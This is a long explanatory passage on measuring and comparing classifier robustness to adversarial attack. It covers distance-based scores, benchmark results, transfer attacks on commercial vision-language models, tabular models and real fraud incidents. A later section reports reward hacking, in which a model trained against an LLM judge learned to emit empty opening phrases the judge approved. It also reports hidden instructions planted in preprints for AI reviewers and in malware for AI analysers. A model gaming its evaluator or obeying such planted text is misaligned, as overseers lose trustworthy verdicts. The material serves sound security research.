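A search or a proof gives a distance for one input, but a bank choosing between two models wants to compare them on all its applicants. The tester has to summarize the distances in a few numbers, each of which omits some information.

Suppose a tester knows the exact minimal distance for the same five denied applicants under two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
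|---|---|---|
| Minimal distances | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 1.00, 1.20 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Denials that hold at a budget of 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Denials that hold at a budget of 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If applicants can misstate their figures by at most 0.2, two of the five can cheat model A and none can cheat model B. Model A still scores better on both the mean and the median distance, because its three large distances outweigh the two small ones in the mean, and the median depends only on the middle applicant.

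Robust accuracy at a budget answers the bank's question directly if the budget is right. It doesn't show how close applicants whose decisions hold at that budget are to the boundary. At a budget of 0.04 the two models look equally safe, although model A's decisions start to flip at 0.05.

The attack success rate measures how often an attack succeeds, but testers calculate it in different ways. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. The success rate is 25% if the tester counts only the 80 inputs the model had right. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, count every wrong answer, including the 20 inputs the model had wrong before the attack, and divide by all 100 inputs, which gives 40%.

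The tester also has to decide what distance to record when a search finds no counterfactual. Recording it as infinite makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite unless the search fails on more than half the inputs, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes. That paper reports both the median and the accuracy at a fixed budget, which together are more informative than either alone.

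### Curves, and the area under them

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget avoids most of these problems. For the five applicants, model B is ahead until the budget reaches 0.5, the two models are tied until 0.6, and model A is ahead after that. The bank can read off the result for whatever budget it considers realistic.

Rankings of real networks change with the budget too. *Adversarial Frontiers* compares 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks, and 17 of them move by at least five places as the Euclidean budget changes. Some of this movement probably comes from very small or very large budgets, where many networks score about the same. Rankings also depend on the measure of distance. One network ranks first when the limit applies to each pixel value but 16th under Euclidean distance.

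To avoid choosing a budget, one could report the area under the curve, but this equals the mean minimal distance, with inputs that the model already gets wrong counted as zero. An applicant with a minimal distance of 0.9 adds one-fifth to the height of the curve up to a budget of 0.9 and nothing after that, so this applicant contributes 0.9/5 to the area. The contributions of all five applicants add up to the mean. The area therefore ranks model A first again.

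*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes a ranking based on this area, the Defense Optimality Index. It divides each model's area by that of an imaginary model that matches the best real model on each input. For A and B, the imaginary model has distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.82, so A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.71. Dividing both areas by the same number can't change their order. The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives all budgets equal weight, including those too large for any attacker to use.

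### CERScore

Sharma and colleagues defined CERScore, their robustness score for opaque models, as the mean distance to the counterfactual:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

Here E is the average over inputs x, and c* is the counterfactual that the genetic search finds for x. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. With exact distances, A would score 0.65 and B 0.58, so a bank worried about changes of up to 0.2 would wrongly choose A.

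CERScore doesn't use the correct labels, so it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that denies every loan applicant has no counterfactuals, so no search can fool it, but it would be useless to a bank. The tester should therefore report accuracy beside the score.

To compare models trained on different data, Sharma and colleagues divide the score by the typical distance between two inputs of the same class:

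NCERScore = E[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ) within class k]

Suppose the bank denies 70% of applicants, who differ from one another by 1.5 on average, and approves 30%, who differ by 2.0. The divisor is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.65, and model B's normalised score is 0.58/1.65, or about 0.35.

This makes the units comparable, but the score now also depends on features the model doesn't use. If the bank records ten more facts about each applicant and the model uses none of them, the sum of changes between applicants grows, but the distance from each applicant to their counterfactual stays the same. The normalised score falls, although the model is as easy to fool as before. A score of 0.12 on one dataset and 0.24 on another is therefore weak evidence that the second model is more robust.

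### The scores for image networks

Sharma and colleagues computed CERScore for three ImageNet networks, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. They measured distance as 1/SSIM, so identical images have a distance of 1. They compared the results with CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound from the network's gradients.

| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
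| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

The two scores rank the networks in the same order, which Sharma and colleagues take as evidence that CERScore works without access to the network's weights. But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated scores would produce the same order one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, though the two may still differ in robustness, and comparing their distances image by image might reveal a difference.

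Inception-v3's apparently safer lead may depend on a few images, because its interval is about five times as wide as the others. If Sharma and colleagues calculated the interval from all 5,000 images in the usual way, the distances have a standard deviation of about 2.9. Since no distance can be below 1 and the mean is only 1.17, a few images must have very large distances. For example, seven images at a distance of about 80 would produce both the score and the interval if the others averaged 1.06, the same as ResNet-50. A counterfactual at distance 80 looks nothing like the original, so the search probably failed on such images. Publishing the median as well would have shown whether the lead depends on them.

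The search also had slightly more access than CERScore is supposed to need. Sharma and colleagues required each counterfactual to be classified as the network's second most likely class, but a tester who sees only the chosen class doesn't know which class is second.

Brendel and colleagues had already measured two of these networks with the Boundary Attack. They squared each image's Euclidean distance, divided it by the number of values in the image and took the median over 250 images. ResNet-50 scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and Inception-v3 scored 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, which makes Inception-v3 easier to fool, the reverse of CERScore's order. However, Inception-v3 normally takes larger images (299 × 299 pixels, against 224 × 224 for ResNet-50), so its squared distances are divided by a larger number. Converting the scores back to distances gives typical values of about 0.132 for Inception-v3 and 0.123 for ResNet-50,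 which makes Inception-v3 slightly harder to fool. The order therefore depends on whether the score is divided by image size, and neither set of figures has an uncertainty interval.

### The scores for small tables

Sharma and colleagues also computed the normalised score for three kinds of model on small datasets. One was a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The table gives each model's score, followed by its reported test accuracy.

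| Data | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The decision trees score lowest on all three datasets, which is plausible because Kantchelian and colleagues also found tree models easy to fool, using exact distances. But part of the gap may come from the search. A tree's boundary runs at right angles to the feature axes, so changing one feature is often enough to cross it. A search that mutates features at random may therefore get closer to the minimum on a tree than on a curved boundary. The neural networks beat the support vector machines by only 0.003 and 0.006 on the last two datasets, which means little without intervals.

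Sharma and colleagues report accuracies on two datasets that are hard to believe. They give 98.61% for the Pima network in the table, 99.6% for another Pima network and 99.20% for an Adult network. Smith and colleagues, who introduced the Pima data in 1988, reached 76% on 192 test cases after training on 576, and later models have usually scored between 75% and 80%. On the Adult census data, good models usually get about 85% to 87%.

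Something seems to have gone wrong with the Pima tests. The breast-cancer accuracies fit a test set of 143 cases, a quarter of the data. A quarter of the Pima data is 192 cases, and no number of correct answers out of 192 gives 98.61%. The other three quarters is 576 cases, and 568 correct out of 576 does give 98.61%, while 469 gives the support vector machine's 81.42%. These may therefore be accuracies on the training data, although averages over several tests could also produce them. The 99.6% can't come from a single test on the stated fifth of the data, because one mistake in 154 cases lowers accuracy to 99.4%.

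A network that has memorised noisy training data usually has a boundary that winds close to many of the examples, so the distances to it should be short. Yet the Pima network has the highest robustness score in the table. The search may have missed nearby parts of the boundary, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Was CERScore the first?

In their 2019 preprint, Sharma and colleagues called CERScore the first robustness score for black-box models "to the best of our knowledge". The 2020 version drops that qualification. The claim is wrong as worded, because Brendel and colleagues had published median distances for several networks in December 2017, using only the networks' predicted labels, though mainly to compare attacks.

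*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, August 2018) defined a "model score" for a public competition. Attackers saw only labels and could make at most 1,000 queries per image. The model's score was the median, over all images, of the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks found. If an attack failed, the organisers used the distance to a plain grey image. The competition drew about 2,000 submissions, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), whose method won by 11.41% in mean distance.

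CERScore was still useful for tables that mix numbers and categories, which the competition didn't cover. For images, the earlier model score was arguably better designed because it used several attacks, limited the queries and was less sensitive to a few extreme distances.

### Scores that combine several measures

*Certifai* (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes the commercial version of CERTIFAI, which averages robustness, fairness, explainability and a performance measure such as accuracy into one trust score, with weights the user can choose. With equal weights, a model that scores 20 on robustness and 95, 95 and 90 on the other three gets 75, the same as a model that scores 75 on all four. A bank worried about fraud should therefore look at the separate scores.

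Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that combines three measures of robustness for tabular models:

score = 100 − (S + M + D)/3

S is the percentage of targeted attacks that reach the target class. M is the percentage of all decisions that change under attack. D is the percentage of the model's original accuracy that it loses. A score of 0 to 20 means "not robust", and a score of 81 to 100 means "very robust". The standard score averages over all attacks, and the worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each measure.

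AURORA gives less weight to implausible inputs when it calculates S and M. It sets a threshold T on the distance between the original and altered rows, and results within T count in full. Beyond T the weight falls steadily, reaching 10% at 2T and approaching zero after that. AURORA adds extra distance to rows that break the rules for categories, but only if they are already beyond T, so an impossible row within T still counts in full.

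Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on a CatBoost tree model they had trained to detect network intrusions from four features: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. They attacked 1,000 rows, first using methods adapted to tabular data and then using methods designed for other kinds of data, without adapting them.

| Attacks | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
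| adapted to tables | 65 | 13 |
| unadapted | 83 | 73 |

The worst-case score of 13 is the most informative of the four. It comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of decisions in under a fifth of a second while staying within the threshold. The standard score of 65 is much higher partly because it includes an attack called ZOO, which found no adversarial examples. ZOO estimates gradients from small changes in the scores, but a tree model's scores don't change between its split thresholds. Leaving ZOO out would lower the standard score to roughly 54.

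The unadapted attacks make the same model look robust. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of decisions, but its altered rows were typically 147 away, while T was about 4, so AURORA reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. If every altered row is implausible, S and M are close to zero and the score can't fall much below 67, so AURORA would still label the model "robust" even if it lost all its accuracy. Silva and colleagues warn users not to treat the 83 and 73 as measures of the model. It would be safer for the tool to give no score when most attacks produce implausible rows.

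The threshold itself is questionable:

T = 2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|

C is the number of categorical features, and Xⱼ contains the original values of numerical feature j. Changing one category adds 2 to the distance, so an attacker can change every category at once without penalty. In the case study, C is 2 and the medians add only 0.03, so T is 4.03.

The numerical part of the threshold T depends on where each feature is centred. It would be better based on how much the feature varies, measured for example by the median absolute deviation. In the loan model, income and debt are standardised, so their means are 0. If their medians are also 0, T is 0 and every deception gets zero weight, however small. If the tester instead measured income and debt in thousands of euros, with medians of 30 and 10, T would be 40, and an applicant could overstate their income by €40,000 without penalty. Silva and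 colleagues scale numerical features before measuring distances, so their threshold depends on the scaling they choose.

The results also include an unexplained figure. For one attack, M is 9.4% before the adjustment and 10.2% after it, although the adjustment can only lower M.

### What to put in a report

Other people can't judge or repeat a test from a single score. A short report on the loan model might contain the following (the results are invented).

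| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | applicant wants approval, sees only the decision, can misstate income by up to 0.5 |
| Inputs | 100 denied applications, chosen at random |
| Search | two label-only attacks, with software versions, settings and number of restarts |
| Queries | at most 1,000 per application |
| Found | an approval within the budget for 21 applications |
| Proved | no approval possible within the budget for 70 |
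| Unsettled | 9 |
| Approvals found, sorted | 16 deceptions, 2 corrections of wrongful denials, 3 undecidable |

These results show that 16 to 28 of the 100 applications allow a deception, because the 3 undecidable cases and the 9 unsettled ones may or may not allow one. The search succeeded on 21 applications, but with a sample of only 100, its success rate on all denied applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

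How robust a model appears can depend on which implementation of an attack the tester uses. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close it came to the best results from the whole set. On CIFAR-10, one implementation of APGD, a well-known gradient attack, scored 90.9%, while the one in another popular library scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of objective. A tester who reports only "we used APGD" therefore omits details that could change the conclusion.

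Reporting both found and proved distances also lets testers compare models properly. *Adversarial Frontiers* suggests rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so stopping early saves time. But a stronger search might lower the established model's curve too. To prove that one model is harder to fool on a given input, the tester needs to certify a distance for that model greater than the distance of a deception found on the other.

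### What European law and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system.

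The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

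The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tester can use these categories to write a threat model that others will understand. Neither Article 15 nor the taxonomy sets a pass mark or a standard score, so a bank still has to choose an attack budget and explain why it is realistic.

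## How easily classifiers in use have been fooled

There is no official pass mark, so a tester can judge a classifier's score only by comparing it with the results of attacks on other classifiers. This comparison is easiest for image classifiers, because researchers have settled on a few test sets and limits on how much an attack may change an image. It is hardest for the classifiers that banks and platforms use, because these companies rarely publish their classifiers' failures.

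### The best image networks

Image networks with standard training have almost no robustness to attack. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed one that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% when an attacker who knew its parameters could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range. The best defended network on the leaderboard classified 73.71% of images correctly under the same conditions.

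The table adds the best results for other data and limits, taken from the project's page on PyPI, an index of Python software. The last column shows the share of correct decisions that the attacks overturned.

| Data | Limit on changes | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 11% |
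| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.2% | 42.7% | 43% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.6% | 59.7% | 24% |

These figures come from attacks, so true robust accuracy may be lower. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of at most 35.5% at the 8/255 limit, far below the accuracy measured under attack.

Progress in defending CIFAR-10 classifiers has slowed. The best robust accuracy against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 rose from 44% in 2018 to almost 60% in 2019, then gained another 14 points over the next five years. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 networks defended against such attacks in *VanillaBench*, none published after 2024.

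The second-place network was made by adding a step called MeanSparse to the record holder, which filters small variations out of the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, under an attack that treated the new step as smooth when computing gradients. Similarly, another network scored 71.07% without MeanSparse. With it, the network scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adapted attack. MeanSparse seems to have made these networks harder for AutoAttack to break without making them more robust.

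Defended networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, but the size of the loss depends on which networks are compared. RobustBench's undefended network is only 1.1 points more accurate than the record holder. Bunzel finds average gaps of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 points on ImageNet between defended networks and the best undefended ones on record, which reach 99.5% and 91%. Those gaps also reflect differences in design and training data. Between networks of exactly the same design, Bunzel finds gaps of 7.9 and 8.5 points.

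Even the matched figures may not apply to the best networks. The record holder trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, which would probably have helped an undefended network too. Measuring how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images would require training the same network on the same data with and without attacks.

### How people do on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained the record CIFAR-10 network, also tested whether people could correctly label the images that fooled it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they found that the network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under attack, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would label all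 the other images correctly, human accuracy is 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%.

The human figure is probably too high, since people would surely have missed a few of the other 7,371 images. It also doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool people, because the changes were aimed at the network. The figure is a rough estimate because there were only three raters, all from the research team.

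Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the right object. They counted an image as clear if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if two of the four raters, who included GPT-4, labelled it correctly. For 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect produced a picture of something else. A tester sorting the results would count many of these as justified changes or as undecidable. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

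Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from several hundred training runs that robust accuracy on the standard test will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power, close to their estimate of human accuracy. They add that reaching that level with current methods would take an impractical amount of computing power.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested visible changes instead of faint ones on larger photographs, laying geometric patterns over images from ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. People and models both classified the images almost perfectly without the patterns. At the strongest setting, with the patterns about half opaque, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. People's accuracy fell gradually as the patterns became more opaque, while two of the models stayed accurate at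 first and then dropped sharply. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can therefore use changes that the RobustBench limits rule out.

### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer questions about pictures. A user can turn one into a classifier by asking it to reply with only a category name. The companies that make models like GPT-4o don't release the parameters, so attackers usually prepare images on open surrogate models, most often CLIP.

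*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP to alter images to make other models assign them to a chosen class. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, the attack succeeded on 80% of images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% against GPT-4 and 54% against GPT-4o. That limit is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and people may well notice such changes. GPT-4 flagged 10% of the attack images as suspicious, and GPT-4o flagged 24%.

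The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks agents that are supposed to respect a price limit, using altered pictures. Its success rates against GPT-4o, which are rounded and meant only as a description, were:

| Surrogates | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 alone | 16% |
| Qwen-VL alone | 13% |
| both | 41% |
| both, plus MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
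| all three, plus InternVL | 45% |

Adding a second surrogate model nearly tripled the success rate, but adding more helped little. An attack that works on two models probably exploits something they have in common, which GPT-4o may also have. In a separate test on image encoders (the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers), the same kind of attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP but only 39% to 45% of the time on two encoders outside the CLIP family.

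Results on open models are a poor guide to how easily commercial ones can be fooled. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, prepares its images on a particular version of CLIP. Two of its open targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use that same version as their encoder. The attacker therefore already has their encoder's parameters, which makes these two models much easier to fool than one with an unknown encoder.

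*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts a new attack as winning on an image if it makes the model's description less similar to the picture than an older attack does. The new attack won 67% of comparisons on Claude 3.5, 62% on GPT-4o and 57% on GPT-4o-mini. These figures don't show how often either attack succeeded, because a model that described every picture almost correctly could still produce them.

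Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2024 or earlier. Later models may resist these particular images better, but confirming that would require repeating the test.

### Tabular models, including foundation models

Djilani and colleagues provide the widest comparison of old and new models on loan applications and similar data. They attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and seven conventional models from TabularBench. The altered rows still had to follow TabularBench's rules on what counts as a valid row. They used the Constrained Adaptive Attack, with a distance limit of 0.5 and 100 rounds of genetic search. The table shows the percentage of the attacked class (rejected loans, phishing addresses and patients who died) that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

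| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (neural network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
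| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The foundation models are neither the best nor the worst on any of the three datasets. High accuracy gave little protection, since most of the phishing models lost more than two-thirds of their correct answers even though all of them were very accurate. The nine credit models were weak, all scoring about 0.25 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it is less surprising that many of their decisions were easy to change.

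The table overstates the random forest's robustness on credit data because the direct search against it was weak. Trees have no useful gradients, so the random forest and XGBoost, which rank second and third, faced only the genetic half of the attack. Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on altered rows prepared for the others. Rows prepared for VIME cut the random forest's accuracy on rejected loans to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% in the table.

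On the phishing data, no transferred attack did better than the direct one against the random forest, so the forest's 48.3% may be more informative. On the intensive care data, the forest did worse than every model except TabNet, so the results don't support a general claim that tree ensembles are harder to fool. A tester who has the model's parameters could try an exact solver, but the nine credit rules are non-linear and the usual integer program can't express them directly.

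STG kept the most correct decisions on all three datasets. It learns to ignore some of its input features, which may leave an attacker fewer to exploit. On credit and phishing data, transferred attacks did less damage to STG than the direct attack, so STG shows no sign of the problem that affected the random forest.

The foundation models' figures are probably too high as well. On credit data, rows prepared by attacking VIME reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, while attacking TabICL directly reduced it only to 10.2%. On phishing data, both foundation models lost more than half of their remaining accuracy when the genetic search went from 50 rounds to 200, so 100 rounds weren't enough. A gradient attack alone would have been even more misleading. The gradient half of the attack left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy on phishing data, the highest of any model, but the genetic search then reduced that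 to 20.2%.

When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker's copy of a foundation model only a tenth of the target's example rows, attacks on the intensive-care data worked nearly as well as with all of them. On the phishing data, having the target's exact rows gave the attacker a clearer advantage.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how these models reach a decision and then designed changes to break them. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it took a vote among a handful of similar example rows. TabICLv2, a later version of TabICL, behaves as if it averaged each class's examples and chose the class with the nearest average. The two are almost equally accurate on 49 datasets but fail in different ways. Flipping the labels of the examples that TabPFNv2 relies on most corrupts its vote, while TabICLv2 is sensitive to changes that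 keep the order of the values but distort the distances between them.

Some of these changes alter the example rows instead of the input being classified, so an attacker would need access to the bank's records, which an ordinary applicant doesn't have. The difference between the two mechanisms may also help explain why attacks prepared on one foundation model often failed on the other. On phishing data, rows prepared on TabPFNv2 left TabICL with 67.2% accuracy.

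### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers. A judge that compares an answer with a reference solution and returns "correct" or "incorrect" is a classifier, and such judges have been very easy to fool.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many language models used as judges accept empty answers. The judges sometimes marked an answer correct when it was only a punctuation mark, or an opening phrase that promised a solution and then stopped. The weakness affected GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 as well as open models, to very different degrees. In the worst combinations of judge, phrase and test set, the judge accepted more than half of the empty answers.

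Researchers found the problem while training a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward. The model stopped solving problems and produced only short opening phrases, because the judge kept approving them. Nobody had set out to attack the judge, but training searches for outputs that get a favourable verdict, and these phrases were an easy way to get one.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on additional empty answers labelled as wrong, which brought its error rate on such answers close to zero. The training fixes the judge's errors on the known phrases and others like them, but the result doesn't show how well the judge would resist a search designed to fool it.

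Language models that judge which of two answers is better have a similar weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. It reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses such a judge. They had optimised the reply to fool the judge, so the result shows what an attacker can do but doesn't measure how often the judge errs on answers that aren't designed to fool it.

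People have tried to influence such verdicts outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, hidden in text that was white or too small for a human reader to see. One author defended the instructions as a way to catch reviewers who have AI write their reviews against the rules. The reports do not establish that any paper got a better review because of the instructions.

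### Products and services that attackers got past

The 2019 attack on Cylance, an antivirus product built on machine learning, is still among the best-documented cases for security products. That July, researchers at the company Skylight Cyber reported that they could get malicious files past Cylance by adding harmless text to them. This worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of that May and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Spammers used much the same method in 2004, when they added "good words" to their messages. Finding the right text was harder for the researchers, who first had to reverse-engineer the product to learn what made its model more likely to pass a file. Cylance's owner then changed the product.

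In September 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that Proofpoint's email filter was leaking its scores in the headers of the messages it processed, when it should have revealed only whether a message arrived. They collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them to learn which content scored well. An attacker could have used this to write malicious emails that got good scores.

Criminals have also fooled identity checks. Hong Kong police said fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, CNN reported in February 2024. They used deepfakes to get past facial recognition at least 20 times. The police figures don't include failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

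Some deceptions took hardly any skill. When new British rules on age checks took effect in July 2025, users reported passing Discord's face-based check with a character from a video game, and journalists who tried it succeeded. A distance limit doesn't describe this attack, because the user shows the camera a different face rather than slightly altering an existing image.

Other attempts have failed. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program that contained an instruction for any AI model analysing it to report that it was harmless. The models Check Point tested did not follow the instruction. The program seemed to be an early experiment, but it suggests that malware writers had begun trying to deceive language models as well as conventional scanners.

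### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The results so far come from very different settings:

| System | Setting | What the attacker had | Allowed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | laboratory | parameters | 8/255 per value | 21% of correct decisions overturned |
| XGBoost, rejected loans | laboratory | probabilities | distance of 0.5 | 85% of correct decisions overturned |
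| GPT-4o | commercial model, researchers' images | a surrogate | 16/255 per value | 54% success |
| Cylance | commercial product, researchers' files | the product's code | added text | close to 90% success |
| Hong Kong identity checks | in use, real criminals | stolen identity cards | no limit | at least 20 deceptions, total attempts unknown |

Only the last row involves a real attacker. It is also the only row without a success rate and the only one in which nobody tried to keep the change small.

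Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that this is typical. Their evidence includes phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which compared screenshots of web pages with those of well-known brands. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or covering part of a logo, and the pages showed little sign of the calculated noise common in research papers.

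They also describe how a large social network detects abuse. Its classifiers work alongside fixed rules, account histories and human reviewers, so an attacker who fools one model may still fail. The attacker often doesn't know which model made the decision, or whether a model made it. They conclude that researchers should describe the whole system and count the attacker's costs, much as Kireev and colleagues do for tabular data.

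The argument fits most of the incidents. The Discord users needed only a video game, and the Hong Kong fraudsters used stolen cards and deepfake software. Pearce and Landers trained a surrogate and Skylight Cyber analysed a model in detail, but they were researchers who had time for this work and wanted to publish a result.

The evidence is weaker on attacks that nobody notices. An analyst who looks at the page can easily recognise a blurred logo, but a fraudulent loan application with a carefully calculated income looks like any other. If the borrower defaults, the bank will probably attribute the loss to bad luck. Collections of known incidents therefore overrepresent crude attacks, though nobody knows by how much.

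Gradient attacks have also become cheaper to attempt since 2022, when they required an expert. In the 2025 tests by Carlini and colleagues, an AI agent could attempt one on a published defence for less than $4, although it usually failed. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. By that reasoning, more attackers will use gradient attacks if AI agents become reliable at them, at least against models whose parameters the attackers can obtain or copy.

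For a bank, crude deceptions such as forged payslips are a more urgent problem than subtle ones, but a test with a small distance limit can miss the crude ones. The tester should therefore try crude deceptions first and then search for subtle ones.

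## Making decisions harder to manipulate

The simplest defence against forged payslips is to verify them. In the loan model, verifying debt with a credit bureau cut the attack success rate by about two-fifths without changing the model. But checks cost money and delay honest applicants, and some inputs, such as photographs, cannot be verified this way. A bank can also retrain the model, rely on features that are harder to fake, or reveal less about how it makes decisions.

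### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct class, δ is the perturbation, ε is the attacker's budget and L is the loss. The inner maximum is an attack like those a tester runs, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results.

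Suppose the applicant at (0, 0) is a past borrower who defaulted, so the correct answer is "deny", and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. One training step on the loan model goes as follows:

1. The attack raises income by 0.1 and lowers debt by 0.1, which moves the score from −1 to −0.3.
2. The trainer computes the loss on the altered row. With the usual formula for a denial, ln(1 + e^score), it has risen from 0.31 to 0.55.
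3. The trainer changes each parameter in the direction that lowers this loss. With a step size of 1, the model goes from 3u − 4v − 1 to about 2.96u − 3.96v − 1.43.

The applicant now has to change both features by 0.206 to reach the boundary, up from 0.143. However, an applicant at (0.4, 0), whom the old model approved with a score of 0.2, now scores −0.24 and is denied. Real training steps use many rows at once, so the rows for borrowers who repaid move the boundary back.

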